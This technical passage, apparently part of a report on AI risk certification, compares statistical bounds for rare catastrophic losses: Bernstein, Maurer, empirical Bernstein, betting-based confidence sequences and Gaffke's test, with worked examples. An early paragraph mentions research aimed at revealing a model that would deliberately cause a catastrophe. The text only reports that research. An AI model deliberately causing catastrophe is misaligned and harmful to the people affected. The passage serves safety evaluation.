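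ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its method starts with a description of the input distribution (its averages, correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution) and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any inputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with 5,695 samples does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695.

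Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the average error over randomly drawn weights, for wide networks with certain activation functions. This limit gives little information about any particular network, and training makes weights far from random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method would have to change to handle trained networks, because finer details of the distribution that the method ignores can become important with training.

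For trained networks, the estimates depend on assumptions of independence that the tester cannot verify. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why such assumptions are attractive. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the tester can estimate the three probabilities from about 3 million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. To check this by sampling, the tester would have to measure how often the conditions coincide. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

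Quadratic logit decomposition makes the same kind of assumption when it pairs parts of different activations. It first transforms the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but as Parulekar and Liu point out, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. ARC describes a network for which modelling one layer at a time gives a badly wrong estimate. The network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. A method that cannot model the function treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates 50 per cent.

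Even a complete understanding of the network might not be enough to bound the failure rate, because some of the relevant correlations are in the data and may not be recoverable from the model's weights. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about 8 in a trillion prompts. But people who write one kind of bad prompt may well write the others, and if the three properties always occurred together, the rate would be 2 in 10,000.

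A guarantee would need a proven limit on these errors for the network and inputs in question, and none of the methods provides one. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds and recommend combining them with tests on real inputs. The Alignment Research Center notes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it in every case. The center hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe, which may not require an accurate probability.

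## Using the variance of the loss instead of its range

Hoeffding's bound is wide enough to cover losses with the largest standard deviation that the range allows, B/2. If the losses vary much less than that, a bound based on their variance can be far narrower. Rare catastrophes make the variance hard to estimate, because an outcome that never appears in the sample can account for nearly all of it.

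### Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities

Write σ² for the variance of the loss and σ for its standard deviation. Bennett's inequality has the same structure of proof as Hoeffding's and differs only in how it limits E[exp(λD)], where D is the risk minus the loss. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, expands the exponential as 1 + λD + λ²D²/2 + … and takes the expected value of each term. The λD term vanishes because D has mean zero, and the next one contributes the variance. If D is never larger than b in absolute value, the expected value of Dʳ is at most bʳ⁻²σ², so the variance also controls the remaining terms. The result is

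P(sample average ≤ risk − ε) ≤ exp(−(nσ²/b²) × h(bε/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

Setting b equal to B is always allowed. Bernstein's inequality is a simpler and slightly weaker version, which follows from h(u) ≥ u²/(2 + 2u/3):

P(sample average ≤ risk − ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2Bε/3)).

For large n, the central limit theorem suggests a probability of roughly exp(−nε²/(2σ²)). Bernstein's inequality matches this estimate except for an extra 2Bε/3 in the denominator of the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality has the same form as the estimate, but with B²/4 in place of σ².

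Solving for the width takes some care. A direct solution gives a B/n term up to twice as large as necessary, and Seldin proves the tighter form:

width = σ × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + B × ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The standard-deviation term in Bernstein's bound shrinks like 1/√n and the range term like 1/n. In the running example, with 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the bound's width is 0.0245 × σ + 100. If σ were B/2, the standard-deviation term would equal Hoeffding's width of 12,239, and the range term would make Bernstein's bound slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

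### Three catastrophe rates

If a catastrophe has loss B and occurs with probability p, and every other loss is at most 1, then the variance of the loss is about pB² when p is small and B is large. The standard deviation is about √p × B, while catastrophes add only pB to the risk. Dividing the bound's standard-deviation term by pB gives √(2 ln(1/δ)/(np)), so the relative precision depends on np, the expected number of catastrophes in the sample.

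| | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes, np | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Samples with no catastrophe | practically none | 37% | 99% |
| Catastrophic part of the risk, pB | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Standard-deviation term | 2,435 | 245 | 24 |
| Range term | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bernstein width | 2,535 | 345 | 124 |

When np is well above 1, using the variance tightens the bound, as its advocates claim. The width is about a fifth of Hoeffding's and a quarter of the risk, and the sample contains enough catastrophes to estimate σ.

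When np is near 1, the two terms are of similar size and the width is more than three times the risk. The sample also gives an unreliable estimate of σ, since more than a third of samples contain no catastrophe.

When np is well below 1, the range term dominates, and the width is over a hundred times the catastrophic part of the risk. Almost every sample contains only ordinary losses, so its standard deviation is at most 0.3 when those losses average 0.1, whereas the true σ is about 1,000.

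Lugosi explains the change of behaviour through the Poisson distribution, which approximates the number of rare events in a large sample. The probability of seeing none is about exp(−np), which falls exponentially in p rather than p², so the uncertainty about a very rare event shrinks like 1/n.

The losses alone are not enough to calculate these widths, because the widths depend on the true σ. A tester has to replace σ with an upper bound that is either assumed or derived from the data.

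### Why an upper bound needs only the second moment

The range term in the table is larger than necessary for an upper bound on the risk. Such a bound only has to account for samples whose average loss is below the risk, and since losses are never negative, no single loss can be below the risk by more than the risk itself. Seldin's version of Bernstein's inequality requires only that the risk minus the loss never exceeds b, so b can be the risk instead of B, and the range term shrinks almost to zero.

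Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, removes it completely. His inequality uses the second moment E[X²], the expected value of the squared loss, and needs no maximum loss:

P(sample average ≤ risk − ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2E[X²])).

The proof rests on the fact that exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0. Replacing x with βX, where β is positive, and taking expected values gives

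E[exp(−βX)] ≤ 1 − β × risk + β²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp(−β × risk + β²E[X²]/2).

To complete the proof, we multiply over the n independent losses, apply Markov's inequality and choose β = ε/E[X²]. The argument still works when losses can be huge, because exp(−βX) is close to zero when X is large. To bound the probability that the sample overestimates the expected loss, the proof would need exp(βX) instead, which is enormous when X is large.

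The corresponding width is √(2E[X²] ln(1/δ)/n). For a catastrophe rate of one in a million, E[X²] is about 1,000,000 and the width is 24.5, compared with 124 from Bernstein's inequality.

The developers in the running example do not know E[X²]. What they do know is that every loss X lies between 0 and B, so X² is at most B × X, and E[X²] is at most B × risk. Substituting this limit gives

risk − sample average ≤ √(2B × risk × ln(1/δ)/n).

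If every loss in the sample is zero, squaring both sides and dividing by the risk leaves

risk ≤ 2B × ln(1/δ)/n.

This is 599 in the running example, and the actual sample average of 0.1 changes it by less than one unit. So the result depends on B again whenever the tester has to bound the second moment without knowing the distribution. The bound on the second moment is exact for a loss that is always either 0 or B, which is close to the case the developers are worried about.

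The figure of 599 is far below Hoeffding's 12,239 but about twice the kl bound's 300. Maurer notes that this form of his inequality is weaker than the kl bound when all losses have the same maximum. This form is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality whenever the risk is below B/4.

### Estimating the variance from the sample

An empirical Bernstein bound replaces the unknown variance with one computed from the data. Let V be the sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator. After rescaling from losses between 0 and 1 to losses with range B, the bound of Maurer and Pontil states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

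risk ≤ sample average + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For a fixed system, every term on the right side of the bound is known once the tests are complete and B is set. Maurer and Pontil also use the bound to choose between predictors, in a method called sample-variance penalization.

The proof first shows that the sample variance is unlikely to be far below the true one. Suppose that the losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one loss can lower n × V by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible reductions, one for each loss, add up to at most n²V/(n − 1). A concentration inequality for functions with these properties gives

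P(σ² − V > s) ≤ exp(−(n − 1)s² / (2σ²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/2 and completing the square turns this into a limit on the standard deviation:

σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

The other half of δ goes to Bernstein's inequality, so by the union bound both statements hold with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the upper bound on σ can replace σ in Bernstein's inequality. The uncertainty in σ then adds at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the width, and the original range term adds at most ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), which gives the factor of 7/3.

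In the running example, the sample variance is at most about 0.09, so the term containing V adds less than 0.01. The remaining term is

7 × 1,000,000 × 3.689 / (3 × 9,999) = 860.8,

and the upper bound is about 861. Of this, 738 comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. Although the observed standard deviation is at most 0.3, the proof can only limit the true one to about 27,000.

Seldin describes the width added by estimating the variance as relatively small. That is true when the term containing V dominates, but here estimating the variance accounts for most of the width.

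Because the losses are nonnegative, we can remove most of the other 123, leaving about 738. Seldin also mentions a refinement by Gao and Zhou that replaces n − 1 with n in the last term, which lowers the bound by less than 0.1.

A larger sample lowers the empirical Bernstein bound much faster than Hoeffding's. If no catastrophe occurs, its width falls to 1 after about 8.6 million tests, compared with 1.5 trillion for Hoeffding's. But Hoeffding's bound is lower for very small samples, even when all observed losses are identical. In that case, at δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes lower only when n reaches 52. This threshold does not depend on B, because both widths are proportional to B when the sample variance is zero. If the sample standard deviation stays above about 45 per cent of B, Hoeffding's bound remains lower at every sample size.

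The empirical Bernstein bound is most useful when losses vary little around an average that is far from both extremes. For 10,000 losses between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the empirical Bernstein width is 0.0022, while the kl width is about 0.012. The kl bound is wider because it must also hold for losses that are always 0 or 1, which have the largest variance possible for a given mean. Losses from a rare catastrophe are close to that extreme, so variance-sensitive methods improve little on the kl bound there.

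Part of the gap between 861 and 300 comes from the method of proof. Seldin's textbook also contains the "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which skips the separate estimate of σ and works with the average squared loss in the sample. For any λ between 0 and 1/B that the tester fixes in advance, the risk is at most

sample average + [(−λB − ln(1 − λB)) / (λB²)] × average squared loss + ln(1/δ)/(λn),

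with probability at least 1 − δ. With λ = 0.99/B, the running example gives a bound of about 303, almost as low as the kl bound. The choice is a gamble on seeing no catastrophe. After one catastrophe in 10,000 tests, this bound would be 768, while the kl bound would be 574 and the empirical Bernstein bound about 1,230. A tester who prefers to choose λ after seeing the losses can use a grid of values and pay for the choice with a union bound. The grid that Seldin describes gives 921 in the running example, which is worse than Maurer and Pontil's bound.

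The union bound loosens the bound in large samples too. With δ = 0.05, using ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) makes the standard-deviation term 11 per cent larger. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calls a bound sharp if its leading term approaches that of Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. Maurer and Pontil's bound is not quite sharp by this definition. Dividing δ unevenly between the two statements can make it sharp, but some newer bounds are still tighter in experiments.

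### An unseen catastrophe also hides the variance

The usual way to put error bars on an average is to take the sample standard deviation, divide it by √n and multiply by a constant from the normal distribution. In the running example this gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit of at most

0.1 + 1.645 × 0.3/100 = 0.105.

This interval has the same problem as the t interval. A sample without a catastrophe understates both the average and the variance, so the interval is narrowest in the samples where the average is most misleading. If the catastrophe rate is one in 10,000, the risk is about 100, yet 37 per cent of samples would still produce a limit near 0.105.

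Resampling the data (bootstrapping) has the same defect, because no resample can contain a catastrophe that the original sample lacks.

The failure is easier to see with yes-or-no outcomes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) point out that the normal interval has zero width when a language model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulated benchmarks with 100 questions, a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. They consider the method adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

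That advice does not apply to rare catastrophes. In the simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so failure rates near one in a million almost never arose. In the running example, the normal interval is useless even with 10,000 tests.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the error of the normal approximation. Even if the tester knew the variance, the guaranteed limit on the error in the coverage probability would be about 0.47/√(np), where np is the expected number of catastrophes in n tests. To bring this limit below one percentage point, np has to exceed about 2,250, which means over 2 billion tests for a catastrophe rate of one in a million.

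The approximation is often better than this worst case, but it is poor when np is small. With five expected catastrophes, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true rate in only about 87 per cent of samples, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

Bai and Lam call it circular to check np by counting the catastrophes in the sample, because inferring np from the count already relies on the kind of approximation in doubt. They recommend the exact Clopper–Pearson interval when the confidence level has to be guaranteed.

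Bowyer and colleagues prefer two less conservative methods, Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After 10,000 tests without a catastrophe, the one-sided Bayesian limit is almost equal to the exact one. Wilson's is 0.00027, which corresponds to a catastrophic loss of 270. This is below 299.5, the minimum for any valid method, so Wilson's limit cannot have 95 per cent coverage for every catastrophe rate. At rates just above 0.00027 it fails in about 6.7 per cent of samples, which is a small error compared with the normal interval's.

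Testing an interval method on existing data may not reveal the problem. If a benchmark samples only from a dataset whose outcomes are all the same, a zero-width interval will appear correct every time. André and colleagues warn that such intervals hide the uncertainty about unobserved data.

The empirical Bernstein bound avoids the error only because of its last term, which shrinks like 1/n. Textbooks often treat such terms as minor corrections, so an analyst might omit it. In the running example, that would reduce the bound from 861 to about 0.108, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold. Anyone checking a variance-sensitive bound should therefore look for this term.

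### Assuming a catastrophe rate

A tester can get a much lower bound by assuming a value for the variance or the second moment. Suppose the developers assume that the catastrophe rate is at most 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. The second moment is then at most about 100,000, and Maurer's inequality gives a width of

√(2 × 100,000 × 2.996 / 10,000) = 7.7.

The upper bound is about 8, far below 299.5, the smallest bound that could be justified from the losses alone. It can be this small because the assumption excludes the distributions that would require a larger bound.

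The 10,000 tests provide almost no evidence for the assumption. They rule out only catastrophe rates above 0.0003, which is about 3,000 times the assumed value. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the risk would be about 10, above the computed bound. Yet 90 per cent of samples would contain no catastrophe, and such a sample would give the developers no reason to doubt their result.

The variance is also an inefficient way to use this assumption. A catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁷ directly limits the catastrophic part of the risk to 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the ordinary part to 0.112, so the risk is at most about 0.21. Since ordinary losses never exceed 1, the developers could have reached their goal of 1.1 from the assumption alone, without running any tests.

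Assumptions of this kind are unavoidable when a loss has no known maximum, because sampling cannot rule out a rare but enormous loss. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) makes this point with an argument much like the one Hoeffding gave in 1956.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) cites Bahadur and Savage (1956) for the general result that estimating a mean requires knowing in advance a limit on the variance or on some similar measure of the tail. Such a limit can replace B, but like B it has to come from knowledge of the system. If the limit assumes a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁷, establishing that rate by testing alone at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million tests without a catastrophe.

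## Tighter intervals from betting and from Gaffke's test

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities give simple formulas, but some of the width of their intervals comes from that simplicity. Two newer kinds of method compute a bound numerically from the individual losses. One treats the tests as a series of bets, and the other averages the losses with random weights. Both still require a known B, and neither can give a bound below about B × ln(1/δ)/n when the sample contains no catastrophe. They can, however, come closer to that minimum and handle a catastrophe better, and some versions let the tester check the results while testing continues.

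### Testing a candidate mean by betting

Suppose a tester wants to show that the risk is below a candidate value m. In the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets before each test that the loss will be below m. If the stake is λ per unit of loss, a loss of X multiplies the wealth by

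1 + λ(m − X).

The expected value of this factor is 1 + λ(m − risk). The stake may depend on earlier losses but not on the next one. Under the hypothesis that the risk is m or more, the expected value is at most 1, so no strategy can make the wealth grow on average. A large wealth is therefore evidence that the risk is below m. Statisticians use the term e-value for a quantity like this, which is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

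By Ville's inequality, if the risk is m or more, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the tester stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/δ. The expected wealth is still at most 1, so 1/δ times the probability of reaching 1/δ is also at most 1. The tester therefore rejects m once the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05.

To get an upper bound on the risk, the tester plays a separate game for each m, using the same losses, and takes the smallest rejected m as the bound. With the stakes considered below, a higher m always gives a higher wealth. The bound can then be false only if the wealth reaches 1/δ in the game where m equals the true risk, so the tester doesn't need to divide δ among the games.

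Hoeffding's inequality is a special case of betting with an inefficient strategy. Its proof multiplies the factors exp(λ(m − X) − λ²B²/8), which also have an expected value of at most 1 when the risk is m or more. In the running example, λ is only about 5 per cent of 1/B, and the term λ²B²/8 reduces the wealth by 0.03 per cent on every test, a reduction that a fair bet does not have.

### Why a large B forces small stakes

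The wealth must never become negative. The worst possible loss, B, multiplies it by 1 − λ(B − m), so the stake λ can be at most 1/(B − m).

When B is 1, this hardly matters. To reject m = 0.2 when every loss is 0.1, the tester can stake 1.25 per unit. Each test then raises the wealth by 12.5 per cent, so 26 tests bring it above 20. In the running example, the developers want to reject m = 1.1, and the largest stake is about one millionth per unit. A loss of 0.1 then raises the wealth by one part in a million, so 10,000 such tests increase it by 1 per cent, and reaching 20 takes about 3 million tests.

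If every loss is zero and the tester always stakes the maximum, each test multiplies the wealth by B/(B − m). After n tests the wealth is (1 − m/B)^(−n), which reaches 1/δ exactly when

m = B(1 − δ^(1/n)).

This is the smallest bound that any valid method can give for an all-zero sample. With ordinary losses averaging 0.1, the bound after 10,000 tests is 299.6, slightly below the kl bound of 300.4. The difference matters more for the goal of 1.1, which the kl bound reaches only after 3.9 million clean tests. The kl bound uses only the average, whereas the betting method also uses the fact that no single loss was large.

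The maximum stake is risky because one catastrophe reduces the wealth to zero. Any m already rejected stays rejected, but the tester can no longer reject any others. The bound therefore depends on when the catastrophe happens. If it follows 5,000 clean tests, the bound stays at 599 however many tests come later. If it happens on the first test, the tester can never get a bound below 1,000,000.

### Strategies that survive a catastrophe

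The simplest compromise is to stake only a fraction c of the maximum, so that a catastrophe leaves a share 1 − c of the wealth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest one half or three quarters as the upper limit. For small m, the bound after n tests with k catastrophes is then roughly

B × (ln(1/δ) + k × ln(1/(1 − c))) / (cn).

One can also divide the initial wealth evenly among all fractions between 0 and 1 and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total wealth is still valid because an average of fair games is fair.

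| Stake, as a share of the maximum | Bound after 10,000 clean tests | Bound if the first of 10,000 tests is a catastrophe | Clean tests needed for a bound of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 million |
| Three quarters | 399 | 584 | 4.0 million |
| One half | 599 | 738 | 6.0 million |
| Evenly divided | 451 | 685 | 4.5 million |

After a clean sample, all these bounds are far below Hoeffding's 12,239 and the empirical Bernstein bound of 861. Which of these bounds to use depends on how likely the tester thinks a catastrophe is.

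Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adjust the stake to the losses seen so far. For a fixed n, their stake is inversely proportional to the estimated standard deviation, up to the chosen limit. This helps when losses stay close to an average near the middle of the range. In the running example, the estimated standard deviation is so small that the stake reaches the limit within a few hundred tests, and the bound is within a few units of the one in the table.

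*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improves the stakes by accounting for the time left. Suppose a gambler bets on coin tosses and wins only by reaching a target. The gambler should bet everything if one toss is left and the wealth is half the target, and nothing once the target is reached. The method therefore recalculates the stake after every observation, using how many observations remain and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow. Applied to Hoeffding's bets, it gives an interval that is never longer than Hoeffding's and is sometimes shorter. In one simulation, an ordinary Bernstein strategy reached its target but kept betting and lost the gain, while the recalculated version stopped in time to keep it.

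### Confidence sequences

Ville's inequality covers the whole game, so the tester can check the wealth after every test and stop at any time. The bounds computed after each test form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, they are all true at once. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to hold with that probability only for a sample size chosen in advance.

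Confidence sequences, which let a tester stop at any time, are usually wider than intervals for a fixed number of tests n, because the stakes must work reasonably well throughout rather than being chosen to work best for n tests. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, compare the large-sample widths of several confidence sequences. If the standard deviation σ is known, a standard confidence sequence has a width of about σ√(ln t/t) after t tests. At 10,000 tests this is 3.0 × σ/√t, compared with 1.96 × σ/√t for a two-sided 95 per cent normal interval with n fixed.

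The best possible sequences replace ln t with 2 ln(ln t), which grows extremely slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that ln(ln t) is only about 5.2 when t is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. The width of Chugg and Ramdas's simpler sequence shrinks more slowly than that of an established sequence with the optimal rate, but the simpler sequence is tighter except at extremely large sample sizes.

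For rare catastrophes, a developer can check the bound after every test without loosening it. The maximum stake does not depend on n, so the zero-failure bound after t tests without a catastrophe, B(1 − δ^(1/t)), is valid at every t simultaneously. A developer who will give up on certification at the first catastrophe can therefore stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. A developer who wants to continue after a catastrophe needs smaller stakes, which loosen the bound. Repairing the system and starting again is a new attempt with its own chance of a false bound.

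### Gaffke's test

In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a different test, which uses random weights. To test whether the risk is at least m, convert each loss into

Zᵢ = (B − Xᵢ)/(B − m).

These values are never negative, and if the risk is m or more, their expected value is at most 1. Now draw n + 1 random weights D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ that are nonnegative and add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. This is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. One way to draw the weights is to generate n + 1 independent exponential random numbers and divide each by their total. The test statistic is the probability, over the weights alone, that

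D₁Z₁ + … + DₙZₙ ≤ 1.

The test rejects m if this probability is at most δ. Rearranging the inequality gives a simpler way to compute the upper bound. We add one imaginary loss of B to the sample, average all n + 1 losses with random weights, and find the value that this average exceeds with probability δ.

The imaginary catastrophe keeps the bound from being too low when the sample contains no real one. In the running example, its weight averages about 0.0001 but exceeds 0.0002995 with probability 5 per cent, so the bound is 299.6, the same as with the maximum stake. If one of the 10,000 tests is a catastrophe, Gaffke's bound is about 474, regardless of when the catastrophe occurs. This is lower than every corresponding bound in the betting table.

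For yes-or-no losses, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. Its validity for other losses was a conjecture for 21 years, until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in July 2026 in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Their proof holds for every sample size and requires the losses to be independent, but they need not be identically distributed.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, that Gaffke's interval is asymptotically efficient. As n grows, its length approaches that of the normal interval, whereas the variance-adaptive intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remain about 39 per cent longer at the 95 per cent level. The Gaffke and normal intervals agree only once the sample is large enough to contain many catastrophes, so the result doesn't imply that Gaffke's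 bound shares the normal interval's failure when catastrophes are rare.

"Inadmissible" means that another valid test rejects whenever Gaffke's does and sometimes when it doesn't. Ming and colleagues construct such a test for two observations, and it lowers the test statistic by at most 0.052. For three or more, their improvement applies only when all but one or two of the Zᵢ are exactly 1, so it doesn't shorten the interval in general. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) study the version that gives a lower bound on the mean of nonnegative variables. They show that any higher valid bound would have to rank the possible samples differently.

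Independence also makes betting more flexible. A tester normally has to choose each stake before seeing the loss. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) proves that if the expected value of each loss doesn't depend on the others, the tester can instead choose the best constant stake after seeing all the losses, with the same threshold of 1/δ. In the running example, this gives 299.6 after a clean sample and about 574 after one catastrophe. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's test is always at least as strong.

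### Interval lengths in small samples

In *Exact, narrow and fast* (November 2026), Abraham compared Gaffke's interval with eight others. The losses could be 0, ½ or 1, and the nominal confidence level was 95 per cent. For each of 3,321 distributions, Abraham calculated how often each interval contained the true mean and its average length. The lengths below are for two-sided intervals, averaged over all the distributions.

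| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Mean length, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student t | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |

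Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those that keep their guarantee. It was 17 to 20 per cent shorter than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting interval, and 43 per cent shorter than Hoeffding's at n = 30. The empirical Bernstein interval covered the whole range at n = 5 and n = 10, so it was vacuous in the strict sense. The 94.6 per cent figure for betting comes from numerical approximations in the comparison and does not contradict the theorem.

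Student's interval was only slightly shorter than Gaffke's, but in the worst case it nearly always missed the true mean, again because the sample didn't contain a rare outcome. The rarest outcomes in Abraham's grid have a probability of 1 in 80, so five draws include such an outcome only 6.1 per cent of the time. In all other samples the interval has zero length. A finer grid with rarer outcomes would have lowered coverage further.

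We can infer little about the running example from these average lengths, because most distributions in the grid have no very rare outcome. Gaffke's bound improves most on the kl bound when losses take intermediate values or when the sample contains a few catastrophes.

Abraham's free Python and R packages compute the interval in less than a millisecond for any sample size if the losses take a limited number of known values. A tester with continuous losses can round each one up, for example to the next hundredth. Rounding up never lowers the risk, so an upper bound for the rounded losses also holds for the original ones.

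### Gaussian-efficient betting

Gaffke's interval requires independent tests, but betting allows some dependence. With betting, the spread of the losses may change from test to test, but the expected loss on each test, given all earlier results, must equal the risk. Ten thousand copies of one randomly drawn case violate this condition because the first result determines all the others.

Until recently, the cost of this flexibility was a longer interval. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, removed that cost for large samples in November 2026. They start from an idealized version of the problem in which the sum of the losses follows a normal distribution. The most powerful test for a fixed n then rejects m if the final sum is beyond a cutoff. At any point along the way, one can calculate the probability of ending beyond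 that cutoff if m is the true risk. Their strategy chooses stakes that make the wealth, as a share of its target, follow this probability:

stake = f(z) / (p × s).

Here p is the current wealth divided by the target, z is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, f is the normal density, and s is the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the remaining losses. The stake cannot exceed 1/(B − m). Only the choice of stake relies on the normal approximation. The guarantee comes from the rules of the betting game, so it holds even when the approximation is poor.

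The same analysis explains why STaR-Bets is less efficient. Its strategy corresponds to rejecting m whenever the sum crosses a moving barrier, even if the sum would later fall back below the final cutoff. Those cases use up part of the allowed error probability.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compared 99 per cent intervals on nine distributions, with up to a million observations. For every distribution, their new interval was shorter than the STaR-Bets interval once the sample was large enough. At a million observations, it was within 0.81 per cent of the normal interval's length. It was generally shorter than Gaffke's interval for the three distributions with low variance, but for the other six it was often longer in small samples and nearly the same length in large ones.

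A second version beat both competitors in most settings by using a random threshold. At the end of the tests, it compares the wealth with U/δ instead of 1/δ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps the overall error probability at δ, but the resulting bound is a poor basis for certifying a system. Suppose the tester always stakes the maximum in the running example and sees no catastrophe. If U is 0.5, the bound falls from 300 to about 230. About one time in 20, U is so low that the tester rejects every m, and the bound drops to zero even though the sample average is 0.1. Anyone who knows U can see that such a bound is low because of luck. These bounds can fall below the minimum of 299.5 because that minimum covers only methods that always give the same answer for the same losses.

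### Which method to use

Gaffke's bound is the best default when tests are independent and the sample size is fixed in advance. It is as low as the best betting bound when the sample is clean, and it rises less when the sample includes a catastrophe.

If n is fixed and the expected loss stays the same throughout, the tester can use the fixed-threshold version of Gaussian-efficient betting, even though the tests may depend on earlier results. With a very large B, its stakes can reach the maximum, and a catastrophe then reduces the wealth to zero. Limiting the stakes to one half or three quarters of the maximum prevents this but raises the bound after a clean sample. If the expected loss drifts, the tester needs a method such as Chugg and Ramdas's, which bounds the average of the expected losses so far.

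If the tester wants to decide later when to stop monitoring, only a confidence sequence is valid. Betting the maximum fraction of wealth gives the lowest bound if the tester will stop at the first catastrophe, but a tester who intends to continue afterwards should bet a smaller fraction or divide the wealth among several fractions.

The tester has to choose the method and its settings before seeing the losses. Someone who computes three bounds and reports the lowest has to run each at δ/3. In the running example, that raises the clean-sample minimum from 300 to about 409, an increase that likely outweighs the benefit of choosing among the methods.

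## Bounding a predictor trained on the same data

All the bounds so far assume that the developers finished the system before they drew the sample. If they instead used the 10,000 cases to train it, or to choose among several versions, its average loss on those cases tends to be lower than its risk. Seldin explains this in terms of exchangeability. Swapping a sampled case with a new one would not affect a predictor fixed in advance, but it could change which predictor the algorithm chooses based on the sample.

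### A union bound over a finite class

If the algorithm chooses among M predictors that were fixed in advance, the developers can give each one its own bound with an allowed failure probability of δ/M. The probability that any of the M bounds is false is then at most δ, so the bound for the chosen predictor holds however the algorithm made its choice. With Hoeffding's inequality the width becomes

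width = B × √(ln(M/δ) / (2n)).

The bound depends on the number of predictors only through its logarithm. The same method works with any bound for a fixed system, including the zero-failure bound. The last two columns below assume that the chosen predictor caused no catastrophe in the sample.

| Predictors, M | Hoeffding width | Zero-failure bound on the catastrophic part | Clean cases needed to reduce that part to 1 |
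|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,240 | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1,000 | 22,250 | 990 | 9.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 28,990 | 1,680 | 16.8 million |

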